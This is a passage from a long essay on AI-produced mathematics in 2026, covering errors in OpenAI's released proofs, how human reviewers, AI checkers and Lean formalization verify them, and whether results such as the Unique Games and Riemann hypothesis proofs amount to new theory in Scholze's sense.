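Scholze's preference binds nobody else, and a Max Planck director can act on it more easily than most people. Woit notes that a Fields Medal brings job offers that let the winner do whatever he or she wants. Maximilian Stegemeyer, a postdoc in Freiburg, told the taz that applicants for certain posts have so far needed a long list of publications. Someone on a fixed-term contract who refuses AI because they enjoy thinking as much as Scholze does may have to compete with people who use it every day. The Leiden declaration mentions this danger but cannot remove it.

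Mathematicians who refuse to use AI may still lose the pleasure of solving a problem. Stegemeyer knows of two doctoral students who were supposed to solve a problem without AI, and wanted to, until somebody else typed it into ChatGPT and passed on an idea for the solution. After the October release, Tao remarked that one cannot unhear a spoiler. Matt Zaremsky had spent four years on a conjecture with his group, making about one breakthrough a year. He said it was like slowly uncovering a dinosaur skeleton until a company blasted the site with dynamite and handed over the bones.

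So enjoying an open problem depends on other people leaving it open. This probably affects Scholze less than Zaremsky, because Scholze looks for definitions more than for answers to known questions.

It is even harder for one mathematician alone to protect the pleasure of working together. Steven Strogatz of Cornell University endorsed the Leiden Declaration in June, saying hopefully that AI could become "a powerful partner in mathematical discovery". But on 18 November, Deutschlandfunk reported that he described an immense grief among mathematicians. He said mathematics depends on years of shared struggle, in which people ask each other questions, go for walks and stand at the blackboard together. They find meaning and joy in this, and form friendships. Strogatz was describing the "communal spirit" that Scholze had said in June mathematicians must preserve.

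One reply is that mathematicians can struggle together over what AI has written. Nguyen expects that interpreting an AI proof may take "a village of mathematicians", and thinks this could help them see what is worth understanding. Stegemeyer regularly joins an online seminar in Princeton that works through the OpenAI papers. Giovanni Mongardi of the University of Bologna finds the prospect of interpreting AI proofs humiliating, and imagines his colleagues as priests who explain the pronouncements of a Machine-God to the laity.

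The Liquid Tensor Experiment suggests that such work can be better than Mongardi fears. By working through an existing proof together, Commelin's group simplified it and taught its author something about why it worked. Readers of OpenAI's papers, however, have no human author to ask, as Commelin's group did.

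## Errors in AI proofs and how they are found

Scholze's remark about errors was correct when he made it. Experts had been rejecting some AI proofs since at least February 2026, and OpenAI had withdrawn three of its own papers sixteen days before the interview.

### Three withdrawn papers

A day after publishing its 722 manuscripts, OpenAI withdrew three because of a sign error (a plus in place of a minus, or the reverse). The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Some sign errors are harmless, but if an argument needs two equal terms to cancel, a wrong sign makes them add instead.

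One of the withdrawn manuscripts was about Weil classes on certain eight-dimensional spaces. These classes are a well-known test case for the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium Prize Problem, so the error affected more than a minor result.

OpenAI revised fourteen other manuscripts. It repaired proofs, corrected statements, clarified hypotheses and updated one citation, as Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports. Some of the corrected papers had flaws that invalidated their conclusions, according to an article in The Conversation cited in Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

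Accounts differ on who found the sign error. The second Infobae article, which relies on Scientific American, credits outside experts. According to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, OpenAI says it found the problems in an internal audit.

The Deutschlandfunk item names no proof, so we cannot tell which errors Scholze meant. The withdrawn papers are the most likely candidates, since they were recent news and at least one was in algebraic geometry, close to his own field. He may also have meant the mismatch that Hansen's team had found between OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper and its Lean code, or something colleagues had told him.

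After the interview, Liu (2026) reported in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* that OSVerify, a program that searches proofs for mistakes, had found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints on central problems, including the Kakeya problem in four dimensions. Experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's internal review had missed. The preprints' main conclusions survived revision. Liu helped build OSVerify and has an interest in its success, but the experts' confirmation makes the finding more credible.

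### How mathematicians check an AI proof

Mathematicians first have to decide what to read. OpenAI's guide to the October release is about 40 pages long, and Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut found even the list of abstracts overwhelming. Kevin Buzzard, whose blog had carried Scholze's Lean challenge, looked at thirty number theory manuscripts. Only seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a Lean proof.

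The reader then goes through the argument line by line, fills in the skipped steps and confirms that each cited theorem applies in the situation at hand. A step that the reader cannot follow is not necessarily wrong. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, separate four outcomes:

- a confirmed error, such as a false statement with a counterexample;
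- a gap, where a necessary step lacks sufficient justification;
- an omission that a reader can fill without changing the claim;
- an incomplete check, which supports no verdict either way.

They applied these categories to 18 assessments of the ten results OpenAI announced in August. No confirmed error remained in any main result. They classified the proof about Ehrhart's volume conjecture, which limits the volume of certain convex shapes, as incompletely checked because one reviewer found parts of the analysis too compressed to verify. OpenAI had also supplied Lean proofs of all ten results, so that reviewer's doubt is about the written argument more than the theorem.

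Objections need checking too. The audit project at first reported an error in the paper on quantum games. A condition in that paper is about the probability of losing a round, written as the symbol for winning with a bar over it. Software that extracted the text from the PDF dropped the bar, so the condition appeared to be about winning. The objection was reasonable for the altered formula, but the Sienickis withdrew it because the paper did not contain that formula.

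A seminar can divide this work among people who know different parts of the subject. Speakers have to explain each step to people who can interrupt, so they cannot easily skip one they only half understand. Maximilian Stegemeyer, who is joining the Princeton seminar on the OpenAI papers, told the taz that the preprints do not yet meet mathematical standards. He said mathematicians take them seriously anyway because the results are so striking.

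Once readers have confirmed an error, somebody tries to repair the step. If that fails, weakening the theorem or adding a hypothesis may help. Otherwise, the authors have to withdraw the paper. They also have to trace every other paper that uses the faulty result. Alex Townsend of Cornell University was not surprised that OpenAI's sign error had spread to several manuscripts. He thought the company should have announced those verified in Lean first.

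Formalization is the strictest check, and it can reveal gaps that readers have missed, as happened with the algebra paper *An equidistribution conjecture for quotient-closed and submodule-closed subcategories* (2026). On 31 July its author asked OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol to translate the paper into Lean. By the next day the attempt had exposed gaps in two cases of the argument, although several AI reviews had found nothing wrong. The model repaired the gaps and continued working day and night until 7 August.

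### Why the papers are hard to read

Two weeks after OpenAI's 166-page Navier–Stokes paper appeared, mathematicians believed it was correct but had learned little from it, according to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026). Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who uses AI in his research, said "the paper is not written for humans" and needed serious rewriting.

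Reactions to the October papers were similar. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of them AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague could not understand the paper on one of his favourite problems. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile, however, noticed that the papers he looked at cited other mathematicians better.

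Liu says such papers are hard to read quickly because they compress too many steps and use unconventional notation. The way AI agents work probably adds to the difficulty. Danus, a system that Liu helped to develop, runs several agents that add proved facts to a shared collection. In one five-day run, the agents proved 3,157 facts. The proof of the main theorem used 499 of them, in chains up to 54 facts deep. A reader who receives those 499 facts can check that each follows from earlier ones, but may not see which few contain the main idea.

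Human authors usually explain how they came to the proof and what each part is for. Terence Tao wrote in the spring that this narrative is almost entirely missing from AI-assisted proofs, according to The Decoder's *Terence Tao says AI drives idea generation cost to near zero*. Errors are harder to find without it, because a reader who knows what a step should achieve can often see that it fails before checking the details. People can also write proofs that lack this narrative, as the dispute about the abc conjecture shows.

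### AI models as referees

Since AI produces papers faster than people can read them, mathematicians also use AI to check them. Simply asking a model to review a paper is unreliable. Liu and two co-authors used AI to prove the Manin constant conjecture, a question about elliptic curves that had been open for over 55 years. Twelve rounds of checks with models from OpenAI and Anthropic found no error in an early draft. OSVerify then found one and suggested fixes for the three places it affected.

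OSVerify uses two agents. One breaks the proof into pieces and proposes possible errors, and the other judges whether each is real and how serious it is. Its developers tested it with a deliberately weak model on 94 solutions to research-level problems, 59 of them wrong. When allowed to reject at most 5% of the correct solutions, OSVerify rejected 58% of the wrong ones, while a vote among 16 answers from the same model rejected 36%. Relying on a single answer from the model caught none, because the only way to meet the limit was to accept every solution.

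Even the specialised checker missed about two in five wrong proofs in this test, though stronger models should do better. An AI reviewer finding no errors is therefore weak evidence that there are none.

AI judges also report errors that do not exist. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), an AI judge compared a model's proofs with the proofs of the same propositions in Thomas Heath's edition of Euclid. Of the errors it reported over three runs, two experts confirmed 26 and rejected three. In those three cases, the judge had faulted the model's proof for leaving out cube numbers, which Heath's proof covers, but the proposition is only about squares.

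### What a Lean check guarantees

Lean's verdict does not depend on a model's judgment, but it guarantees a result only if the formal proof is complete. Programmers can write *sorry* in place of a step they have not proved, and Lean then issues a warning but still processes the file. Somebody therefore has to check for *sorry* and for extra axioms (statements assumed without proof), which could include the very claim that needs proving. Sienicki and Sienicki report that OpenAI's records list no such placeholders in the main proofs of the August results.

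OpenAI also listed the name, location and axioms of each main statement. In *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, noze points out that checking the translation therefore means reading twelve statements instead of 249 pages. The reader also has to understand the definitions those statements use, but that is far less work than checking the proofs.

Lean cannot check whether a statement means what its author intended, and its arithmetic makes it easy to state the wrong thing. Subtracting one natural number from another in Lean must give a natural number, so 2 − 3 equals 0. Division by zero also returns 0. Both conventions are convenient, and they do no harm if the theorem includes the right conditions, such as requiring that the number being subtracted is no larger than the other.

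If somebody leaves out the condition and writes that n − (n + 1) is a square for every natural number n, Lean will accept a proof, because in Lean the expression always equals 0, which is 0². In ordinary arithmetic it equals −1, which is not the square of any whole number. Lean will also accept a proof that 1/x = 0 has a solution, namely x = 0.

The same kind of slip can turn a hard conjecture into a trivial theorem. In 1948 Paul Erdős and Ernst Straus conjectured that for every whole number n from 2 upwards there are positive whole numbers x, y and z with

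4/n = 1/x + 1/y + 1/z

For n = 5, one solution is 4/5 = 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/20. Suppose someone enters the equation into Lean using natural numbers throughout. Lean rounds down when it divides natural numbers, so 4/5 and 1/2 both become 0. For every n from 5 upwards, choosing x = y = z = 2 then gives 0 = 0 + 0 + 0. The cases n = 2, 3 and 4 are just as easy. Every step would be valid and Lean would certify the proof, but it would not prove the conjecture.

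The fix is to use fractions and require that x, y and z are not zero. Otherwise, since 1/0 = 0 here, someone could drop one of the three fractions by setting its denominator to zero.

An expert would notice these slips in a one-line statement, but less obvious ones can go unnoticed in a long project. When GPT-5.6 Sol had formalized almost the whole algebra paper, a comparison with the manuscript showed that two branches of the main theorem still relied on extra hypotheses that did not follow from the paper's assumptions. Lean had therefore checked a weaker theorem than the paper's. Further work removed the hypotheses.

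The Navier–Stokes mismatch is different because it concerns the argument rather than the statement. If the formal statement is the intended one, the theorem is true whichever argument the code uses. But the check does not certify the argument in the paper, so anyone who studies the paper has to verify that argument separately. Liu says the dispute is about whether the formal statement captures the informal one. If it does not, the problem would be more serious than the mismatch Hansen described.

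Lean also cannot check whether a result is new or important. In January, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solved several problems from the Erdős collection, and another AI system wrote the proofs in Lean. One of the problems turned out to have appeared in China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school pupils.

### How often AI proofs are wrong

The three withdrawn manuscripts make up 0.4% of the October release, or 2.4% with the fourteen revised ones included. Both figures are minimums, since they cover only what had come to light within about two days. They are also a poor guide to how often the model makes mistakes, because OpenAI published only a selection of the output.

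OSVerify found nontrivial mistakes in all eleven papers it examined, but the main conclusion survived in each. This does not contradict the evidence from withdrawals, because a withdrawal means that the argument failed. The eleven papers were also unusually ambitious, so they are not a random sample.

The clearest test of unselected attempts is First Proof, from February 2026. Eleven mathematicians released ten small results from their own current research and asked for proofs. OpenAI published attempts at all ten in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026). At least five were probably correct, but experts found a mistake in one that the company had been confident about, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*. Most assessors accepted six of the ten for Aletheia, a research agent from Google DeepMind. So roughly half the attempts did not hold up or remained in doubt. Scientific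 American reported that experts were questioning some credible-looking solutions almost as soon as the answers were public.

The February rate is not a reliable guide to the October papers, because models have improved a great deal since then. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the October papers to be correct or fixable, but thinks some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the results without a Lean proof. About 42% of the main results, or roughly 156 of the 372, have one.

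Errors elsewhere in the release do not weaken those 156 results. For example, a sign error in a paper about Weil classes is no reason to doubt the Unique Games proof, which Lean has checked. If Scholze's point about errors is used as an argument against trusting AI, it therefore applies to proofs that exist only as text. These include some of the October results closest to his own subject.

### Human errors and the work of checking

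Human papers contain errors too, and formalization is revealing more of them. *GenLimitLib* (2026) reports a gap in a published proof by Moses Charikar and Chirag Pabbaraju, found during work on a Lean library for a theory of how programs can learn to generate a language. Their procedure scores each language in a list, and the proof needed a bound on certain overlaps between languages but did not establish it. A short additional argument supplied the bound without changing the procedure or the theorem.

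A larger project formalized a core theorem behind a celebrated 2020 result on quantum computing. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) lists 20 suspected discrepancies between the formal version and the human paper, all of which the project had resolved by late June. Scholze's own proofs have also had mistakes, and one of those mistakes was fatal.

These cases don't provide an error rate for human proofs, and nobody seems to have a reliable one. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) used GPT-5 to look for mistakes in published AI research papers, but those mistakes need not involve proofs. Whether AI proofs contain more errors than human ones is therefore unknown. To find out, somebody could run OSVerify on human preprints as ambitious as OpenAI's eleven and have experts confirm the results.

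AI papers clearly differ from human papers in how long they take to check relative to how long they take to produce. A human author usually spends months on a proof before a referee spends days or weeks on it, and authors who send out careless work damage their reputations. OpenAI's model needed the equivalent of a few hours for each result. If one specialist checked one manuscript a week, all 722 would take almost fourteen years. In March, months before the release, Tao said that AI was making it almost effortless to generate ideas and that verification was now the bottleneck.

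OpenAI says it will add Lean proofs as it obtains them and fund workshops and conferences on the major results. More Lean proofs would reduce the work of finding errors, though not the work of understanding the papers. According to the taz, AI has made mathematical papers so easy to produce that the preprint server where mathematicians post their work temporarily had to limit submissions.

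## Whether AI has developed a new theory

Checking every AI proof perfectly would not show whether any of them contains a new theory. Lean can confirm that a theorem follows from certain definitions, but not that anyone will want to use those definitions again. When Scholze spoke, the strongest evidence against his view was the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which OpenAI had released seventeen days earlier.

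### The Unique Games proof

Here is a small example of the kind of system that the conjecture is about, on a clock with seven hours:

x₁ − x₂ = 3, x₂ − x₃ = 1, x₁ − x₃ = 5

Adding the first two equations gives x₁ − x₃ = 4, so at most two of the three can hold. With millions of equations it is hard to know which ones to give up. Guessing does badly, because random values satisfy an equation with probability 1/7, or 1/p on a clock with p hours. Khot's conjecture, from 2002, is that for large enough p even reaching 1% is NP-hard when 99% is possible. (p has to be more than 100, since otherwise guessing would already achieve 1% on average.)

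Complexity theorists usually prove such statements by translating a problem known to be hard into the new one. In the translation, they often write each variable's value as a long string of bits, called a code, so that checking two of the bits can expose most false strings. The standard example is the *long code*. If a variable can take three values, the long code for the value 2 is made by listing the strings 000, 001, 010, 011, 100, 101, 110 and 111 and recording the second digit of each, which gives 00110011.

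A *noise test* picks one of the listed strings at random, flips each of its digits with a probability of, say, 10%, and checks whether the code has the same entry for both versions. A genuine long code passes 90% of the time, because each entry depends on only one digit. A fake code that records whether most of the digits are 1 passes only about 80% of the time when the strings have many digits.

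Dana Moshkovitz read OpenAI's paper on the evening of its release. In text messages that Aaronson published, she wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test". The code was neither the long code nor a known shorter one, and she called it a "crazy recursive construction". She still thought there might be a proof that uses a more natural code. These were her first impressions of a paper she found almost unreadable, but she had worked on the problem for many years and knew what people had tried.

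### Whether a new construction is a theory

Scholze's own theories introduced new definitions and led to new questions, and other people used them for other problems. The code in the Unique Games proof is also a new definition, but as of 23 October nobody had used it for anything else and hardly anyone understood it.

That could change. The long code also began as a device inside proofs, in the 1990s, and became a standard tool because researchers kept finding uses for it. But there is reason to doubt that the new code will become one too. Moshkovitz noted that OpenAI also had direct proofs of the conjecture's main applications that don't rely on the conjecture. One application is Max Cut, the problem of splitting a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. Researchers who care mostly about the applications may never need the new code.

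Khot's conjecture itself worked more like a theory, long before anyone proved it. According to Quanta Magazine's *First Big Steps Toward Proving the Unique Games Conjecture* (2018), the conjecture had already inspired discoveries about the geometry of foams and the stability of election systems, and four recent papers had together brought people about halfway to a proof. When rumours of OpenAI's proof reached the field in September 2026, three computer scientists hurried to publish a milestone result of their own, according to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026). OpenAI's model therefore finished something that people had started and were still working on, though it seems to have taken a route that none of them had.

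So "merely given answers" understates this proof. It settles a central question with a strange new construction, and that construction is more than an answer, just as Erdős's random colouring was. But calling it a theory in October would have meant guessing what other people would do with it.

### Primes and the zeta function

Another strong candidate in the October release was the proof of the *quasi-Riemann hypothesis*, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, which is about how evenly the prime numbers are spread.

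Datta (2026) reports in *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle* that there are 78,498 primes below one million and that Carl Friedrich Gauss's method gives an estimate of about 78,627. The estimate is too high by 129. If the Riemann hypothesis is true, the error at one million is at most about 550, and for larger numbers x this limit grows only slightly faster than the square root of x.

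Riemann found the connection through the *zeta function*,

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

This sum over all whole numbers equals a product over the primes, with one factor 1/(1 − 1/pˢ) for each prime p, so the function contains information about the primes. The sum makes sense only when s has a real part above 1, but a standard method extends the function to other complex numbers. The extended function equals zero at infinitely many points with real parts between 0 and 1. Each of these zeros adds a wave to the error in the estimate, with a height of roughly x^β, where β is the zero's real part. The Riemann hypothesis is that every β is exactly 1/2, which would make the waves as small as possible because the zeros come in pairs with real parts β and 1 − β.

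According to kwnorton's *A Quasi-Riemann Is Not the Riemann* (2026), OpenAI's model proved that no zero of the Riemann zeta function has a real part above 7/8. The number of primes below 10¹⁰⁰ has 98 digits, and this result limits the error in estimating it to about 88 digits. The full Riemann hypothesis would limit the error to about 51 digits.

Roberts reports in *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* that Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University said the proof would be "an instant Fields Medal" if a human had done it. He was judging its difficulty and importance, and Fields Medals go to problem-solvers as well as theory-builders. Jonathan Keating of the University of Oxford was more reserved about whether the proof was conceptually new. In Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, he says it uses many things people had toyed with but lacked the courage, foresight or mental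 capacity to put together. Some of the techniques came from earlier work by Alexander Dunn and Maksym Radziwiłł.

The October release also included a proof that *Landau–Siegel zeros* do not exist. These would be zeros, very close to 1, of functions similar to the zeta function, and number theorists had tried for decades to rule them out. Within weeks mathematicians were posting ever simpler versions of the proof, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. Ben Green of Oxford found an elegant one in conversations with OpenAI's Astra and wrote that "no human originality is claimed". Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate at Cambridge, shortened the proof to three pages as a side effect of trying to use more elementary classical methods.

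This supports Scholze in one way, because what remained in Barreto's version was largely classical mathematics in a new arrangement. But human proofs often shrink like this too, and an arrangement that experts had missed for decades is valuable.

The October release contained some unfamiliar ideas. Aaronson noted that the faster method for multiplying tables of numbers took a completely different approach from earlier methods. Still, on 23 October nobody could point to a set of AI-made definitions that others were using to ask and answer new questions, so Scholze's claim fairly described what mathematicians knew at the time.

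### How Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis

Levent Alpöge was already working on the full Riemann hypothesis when Scholze gave his interview. He had begun in earnest on 6 October, found the crucial combination of methods on 15 November and had a more general result a day later, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026). He announced the proof on 20 November. The Lean code has 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that on 21 November the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified that the statement and the proof are correct.

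The more general result covers the *Dirichlet L-functions*, which are related to the zeta function and describe the primes in sequences such as 3, 13, 23, 33 and so on. It does not cover every kind of L-function, as unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) points out.

Most of what is known about the method comes from Alpöge's four-page statement, which thezvi quotes at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. The proof descends from an argument that Sergei Stepanov published in 1969 for a simpler number system, in which the counterpart of the Riemann hypothesis limits how many solutions an equation can have. Stepanov constructed a polynomial with a zero repeated many times at every solution, just as (x − 2)³ has a zero repeated three times at x = 2. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, counting repeats, so if each solution is a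 zero repeated ten times, there can be at most ten solutions.

To show that a polynomial has a zero repeated several times at a point, mathematicians check that its derivatives are also zero there. Whole numbers have no derivatives, so nobody could carry the argument over to the ordinary primes. Alpöge replaces the derivatives with a chain of *theta lifts*, each of which turns one highly symmetric function into another with a different group of symmetries. Each lift stands in for one more repetition of a zero. For a sum over the primes up to X, the chain has about √X lifts, or about 1,000 when X is one million.

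Alpöge says he steered the work. He had been combining two quite different ideas in a simplified setting, and he guided Claude to the corresponding situation for the real problem. He says Claude then "far outpaced" him and suggested the length √X, one of tens of such contributions. In a footnote he admits that he is not yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out and that his account of them "might make zero sense", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*. Steven Strogatz, quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, compared the pair to a skilful jockey on a very fast horse.

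The proof is therefore an awkward test of Scholze's claim. If it contains a new theory, somebody will have to work out how much of it came from Claude, since choosing the length of a chain is an important step but different from inventing the chain.

### What mathematicians have learned from the proof

"We've learned almost nothing mathematically from what they did," Terence Tao said, according to The New Indian Express, which doesn't mention where he said it. He compared the work to strip-mining, which yields all the fruits and leaves the landscape barren. Tao is milder in The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, where he says that the proof will take time to digest and that there is at least a human author to consult. The two remarks are compatible, since people may have learned almost nothing from the proof so far and still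 learn a lot from it later.

The Algorithmic Bridge also reports other reactions. Radziwiłł said that mathematics is about the question "why?" and that this proof "doesn't answer it at all". Andrew Granville of the University of Montreal called what Alpöge released "garbled". James Maynard of Oxford, a Fields medalist, thought the proof could rank among the absolute pinnacles of mathematics once people understand it. The mathematician Christian Blohmann told Deutschlandfunk that the announcement was mainly PR.

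Keating has given the strongest contrary assessment so far. He had recognised many familiar ideas in the quasi-Riemann proof, but Alpöge and Claude's proof looked "completely different" to him at first glance. If that impression holds up, the proof may contain what Scholze found missing, but a first glance at 17 million lines of code is weak evidence.

In March, Tao said mathematicians were fairly sure that a proof of the hypothesis would take either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between two unconnected areas, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. If he was right, the code contains one or the other, whether or not anyone can read it yet.

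Whether the proof contains a new theory or a connection between existing ones matters for Scholze's claim. Before the proof existed, Grant Sanderson discussed both possibilities on a podcast with Dwarkesh Patel, using Fermat's Last Theorem as his example. Mathematicians had developed one body of ideas around elliptic curves and another around modular forms, and both had to exist before anyone could ask the question that connects them. Sanderson expected AI to be good at finding connections, because a model can draw on many fields at once. He thought developing a new theory was a different skill from the one AI had shown.

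From Alpöge's description, the proof looks more like a connection than a new theory. Stepanov's argument and theta lifts are both decades old, and the surprise is that they work together on this problem. Connections can grow into theories, though. According to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*, Hector Pasten said that a correct and understood proof would complete a partial dictionary between branches of mathematics, "something like a Rosetta Stone". He said this before the code had passed its checks, and he was describing what any such proof should do.

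By early December people had made some progress in reading it. Luke Sernau, also of Anthropic, cut the code to 300,000 lines, and volunteers on Tao's blog started a project to turn it into readable text, according to Леви, in *Математика с ИИ ускорилась*. A further version has 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original, and some Fields medalists are beginning to understand the argument, according to Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?*. On 2 December Maynard still believed that no human fully understood it, according to Globes' *מי יקבל את הפרס על פתרון השערת רימן, המתמטיקאי או ה-AI?*. Given this progress, Tao's verdict may be out of date within months.

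### VP versus VNP

Three days after Alpöge's announcement, Anthropic and OpenAI each published a proof of a conjecture Leslie Valiant made in 1979. The conjecture compares two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers. For a table with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, the *determinant* is ad − bc and the *permanent* is ad + bc. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* notes that each has more than six billion terms for a 13 × 13 table.

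Subtracting one row from another does not change the determinant, and by repeating such steps one can calculate a 13 × 13 determinant with fewer than a thousand multiplications and divisions. This shortcut does not work for the permanent, because subtracting rows can change it. For example, a 2 × 2 table of ones has determinant 0 and permanent 2. Subtracting the top row from the bottom row leaves two ones above two zeros, so the determinant stays 0 but the permanent drops to 0.

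Valiant conjectured that no comparable shortcut exists for the permanent. Formally, he conjectured that two classes, VP and VNP, differ. VP contains the families of formulas that one can calculate with a number of additions and multiplications that grows no faster than a fixed power of n. VNP includes everything in VP, as well as the permanent.

Anthropic's model proved that computing the permanent of an n × n table takes at least about n^(c · ∛(log n)) steps for some constant c, a formula derived from the bound in Aaronson (2026), *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The exponent grows without limit, so the number of steps eventually exceeds every fixed power of n. But the exponent grows very slowly, doubling only when n is raised to the eighth power. OpenAI's bound is slightly weaker. Both proofs come with Lean code.

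As Aaronson understood them the day after, both proofs carry out a highly nontrivial compression and end with *diagonalization*, which he calls "the oldest trick in the book". Georg Cantor used it in the nineteenth century. Applied to a list of infinite sequences of zeros and ones, it forms a new sequence by taking the first digit of the first sequence, the second digit of the second, and so on, and changing each one. The new sequence differs from every sequence on the list.

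The proofs also answer a question for which people had already built a theory. Ketan Mulmuley started a programme called Geometric Complexity Theory to find out how large a determinant one needs to express a permanent. Neither AI paper uses it, and the machines found a more direct route. This fits Scholze's picture of AI as something that produces answers.

Amnon Shashua, a computer scientist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, saw more originality. According to Globes' *Approaching super-intelligence*, he said a human mathematician would never have thought to choose the tools that Claude chose. He has a commercial interest in the claim because he runs a startup that uses AI to solve such problems. Even an unexpected choice of tools is a choice among existing ones, unless the compression turns out to be new and to work elsewhere.

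### Results that share a method

There is some evidence of a method that works elsewhere. On 24 November OpenAI published nine more papers, one of which shows that the exponent 2.25 from October, for multiplying two n × n tables, is the best possible. According to Dir.bg's *OpenAI твърди, че е решена десетилетна математическа загадка за умножението на матрици*, every method needs at least half of n^2.25 multiplications or divisions. For n = 10,000 that is 500 million, compared with about a trillion multiplications for the school method and 100 million entries in the result.

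Kasanmascheff reports in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication* that Aaronson was less surprised by the number 2.25 than by the prospect of proving that any exponent above 2 is necessary. The proof relies on a network that sorts a list and compares neighbouring entries to find repeats. If a faster multiplication method existed, it could compress many such networks into one.

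Dir.bg adds that this lower bound is based on a separate OpenAI paper on the geometry of *tensors*. A tensor is a table of numbers with more than two dimensions, and one such table records which products a matrix multiplication has to add up. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that many of the new results come from a common framework based on tensor geometry, and concludes that AI is apparently also creating universal mathematical tools.

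This is the best argument that Scholze's claim had become outdated by December. One would expect an early theory to look like a general paper that supports results on other questions. However, the conclusion is the news site's own, and the site names no specialist who shares it. The tensor paper is about the "asymptotic spectrum", a framework that Volker Strassen introduced in the 1980s for comparing large tensors, so at least part of the theory is his. So far, only the company that produced the paper is known to have used it.

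### Results and directions of thought

In September, Korea JoongAng Daily asked June Huh whether the Navier–Stokes proof opened up new territory. He distinguished a "new result" from a "new direction of thought". The proof was a new result, but it came from a line of inquiry that human researchers had already opened, and OpenAI had put an enormous amount of computing into it. Huh uses Astra and Claude in all of his research and thinks that AI already learns and connects known methods faster than any individual.

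His argument is harder to apply to the later results. For the Riemann hypothesis, Alpöge set the direction, but Claude seems to have worked out much of how to follow it. For VP versus VNP, the AI models did not follow Mulmuley's approach, the best-known human one. Those proofs may well use ideas from another line of human work, and experts will be able to judge this once they have studied the proofs.

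Huh also proposed training an AI on no mathematics later than 1900 to see whether it could match the twentieth century's progress by itself. Its training data would include the Riemann hypothesis and Kurt Hensel's first paper on p-adic numbers, from 1897, but not Grothendieck's geometry, let alone perfectoid spaces.

Historians already know which ideas proved valuable, so the results of the test could be judged immediately. The test is also very demanding, because thousands of people produced the mathematics of the twentieth century and none of them could have passed it alone. Far less text survives from before 1900 than today's models learn from, so a model might fail only because it had too little training data. A fairer version would stop the training data at 2010 and ask for a way to attack the weight-monodromy conjecture. If the model produced something like perfectoid spaces, it would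 have done what Scholze did in 2011. It would be difficult to make sure that the training data contained no later text.

Asking good questions is another part of Huh's new direction. In December the Russian academician Alexei Khokhlov said that AI so far only solves problems that people have posed, and that nobody knows whether it can formulate scientific problems itself, according to Nakanune.ru's *ИИ решил еще две важные математические задачи* (2026). The occasion included another answer of this kind. With Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, researchers had proved that eight smaller copies of any convex solid are enough to cover it, a case of a conjecture from 1957. (A cube needs all eight, because no smaller copy can reach two of its corners.)

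This matters, Defector suggests, because mathematicians have traditionally come up with new conjectures while struggling with old ones. An AI model also spends a long time on failed attempts before it finds a proof, and those attempts might contain good questions. But OpenAI asked its model for solutions, so nothing prompted the model to write them down.

### How long a good idea takes to show its worth

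Some mathematicians expect AI to build theories soon. Jacob Tsimerman and Richard Borcherds both thought any human advantage there would be short-lived. In December 2025 some experts speculated that AI might invent new fields of study in the near future, according to Live Science's *AI is solving 'impossible' math problems*. In the same article Tao predicted that within a few years AI would sweep through the literature and suddenly solve thousands of conjectures, a few of them high-profile. Ten months later OpenAI released hundreds of results. Forecasters have also been too cautious. One week before the Riemann proof, they still expected a proof in 2035, according to thezvi.

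These failed predictions are a reason not to trust confident statements about what AI will be unable to do. They are weaker evidence about whether AI can develop theories, because they all concerned problems with a definite answer. A company can train a model on such problems by rewarding proofs that pass a check. No such check exists for a good definition, which may not prove useful for years.

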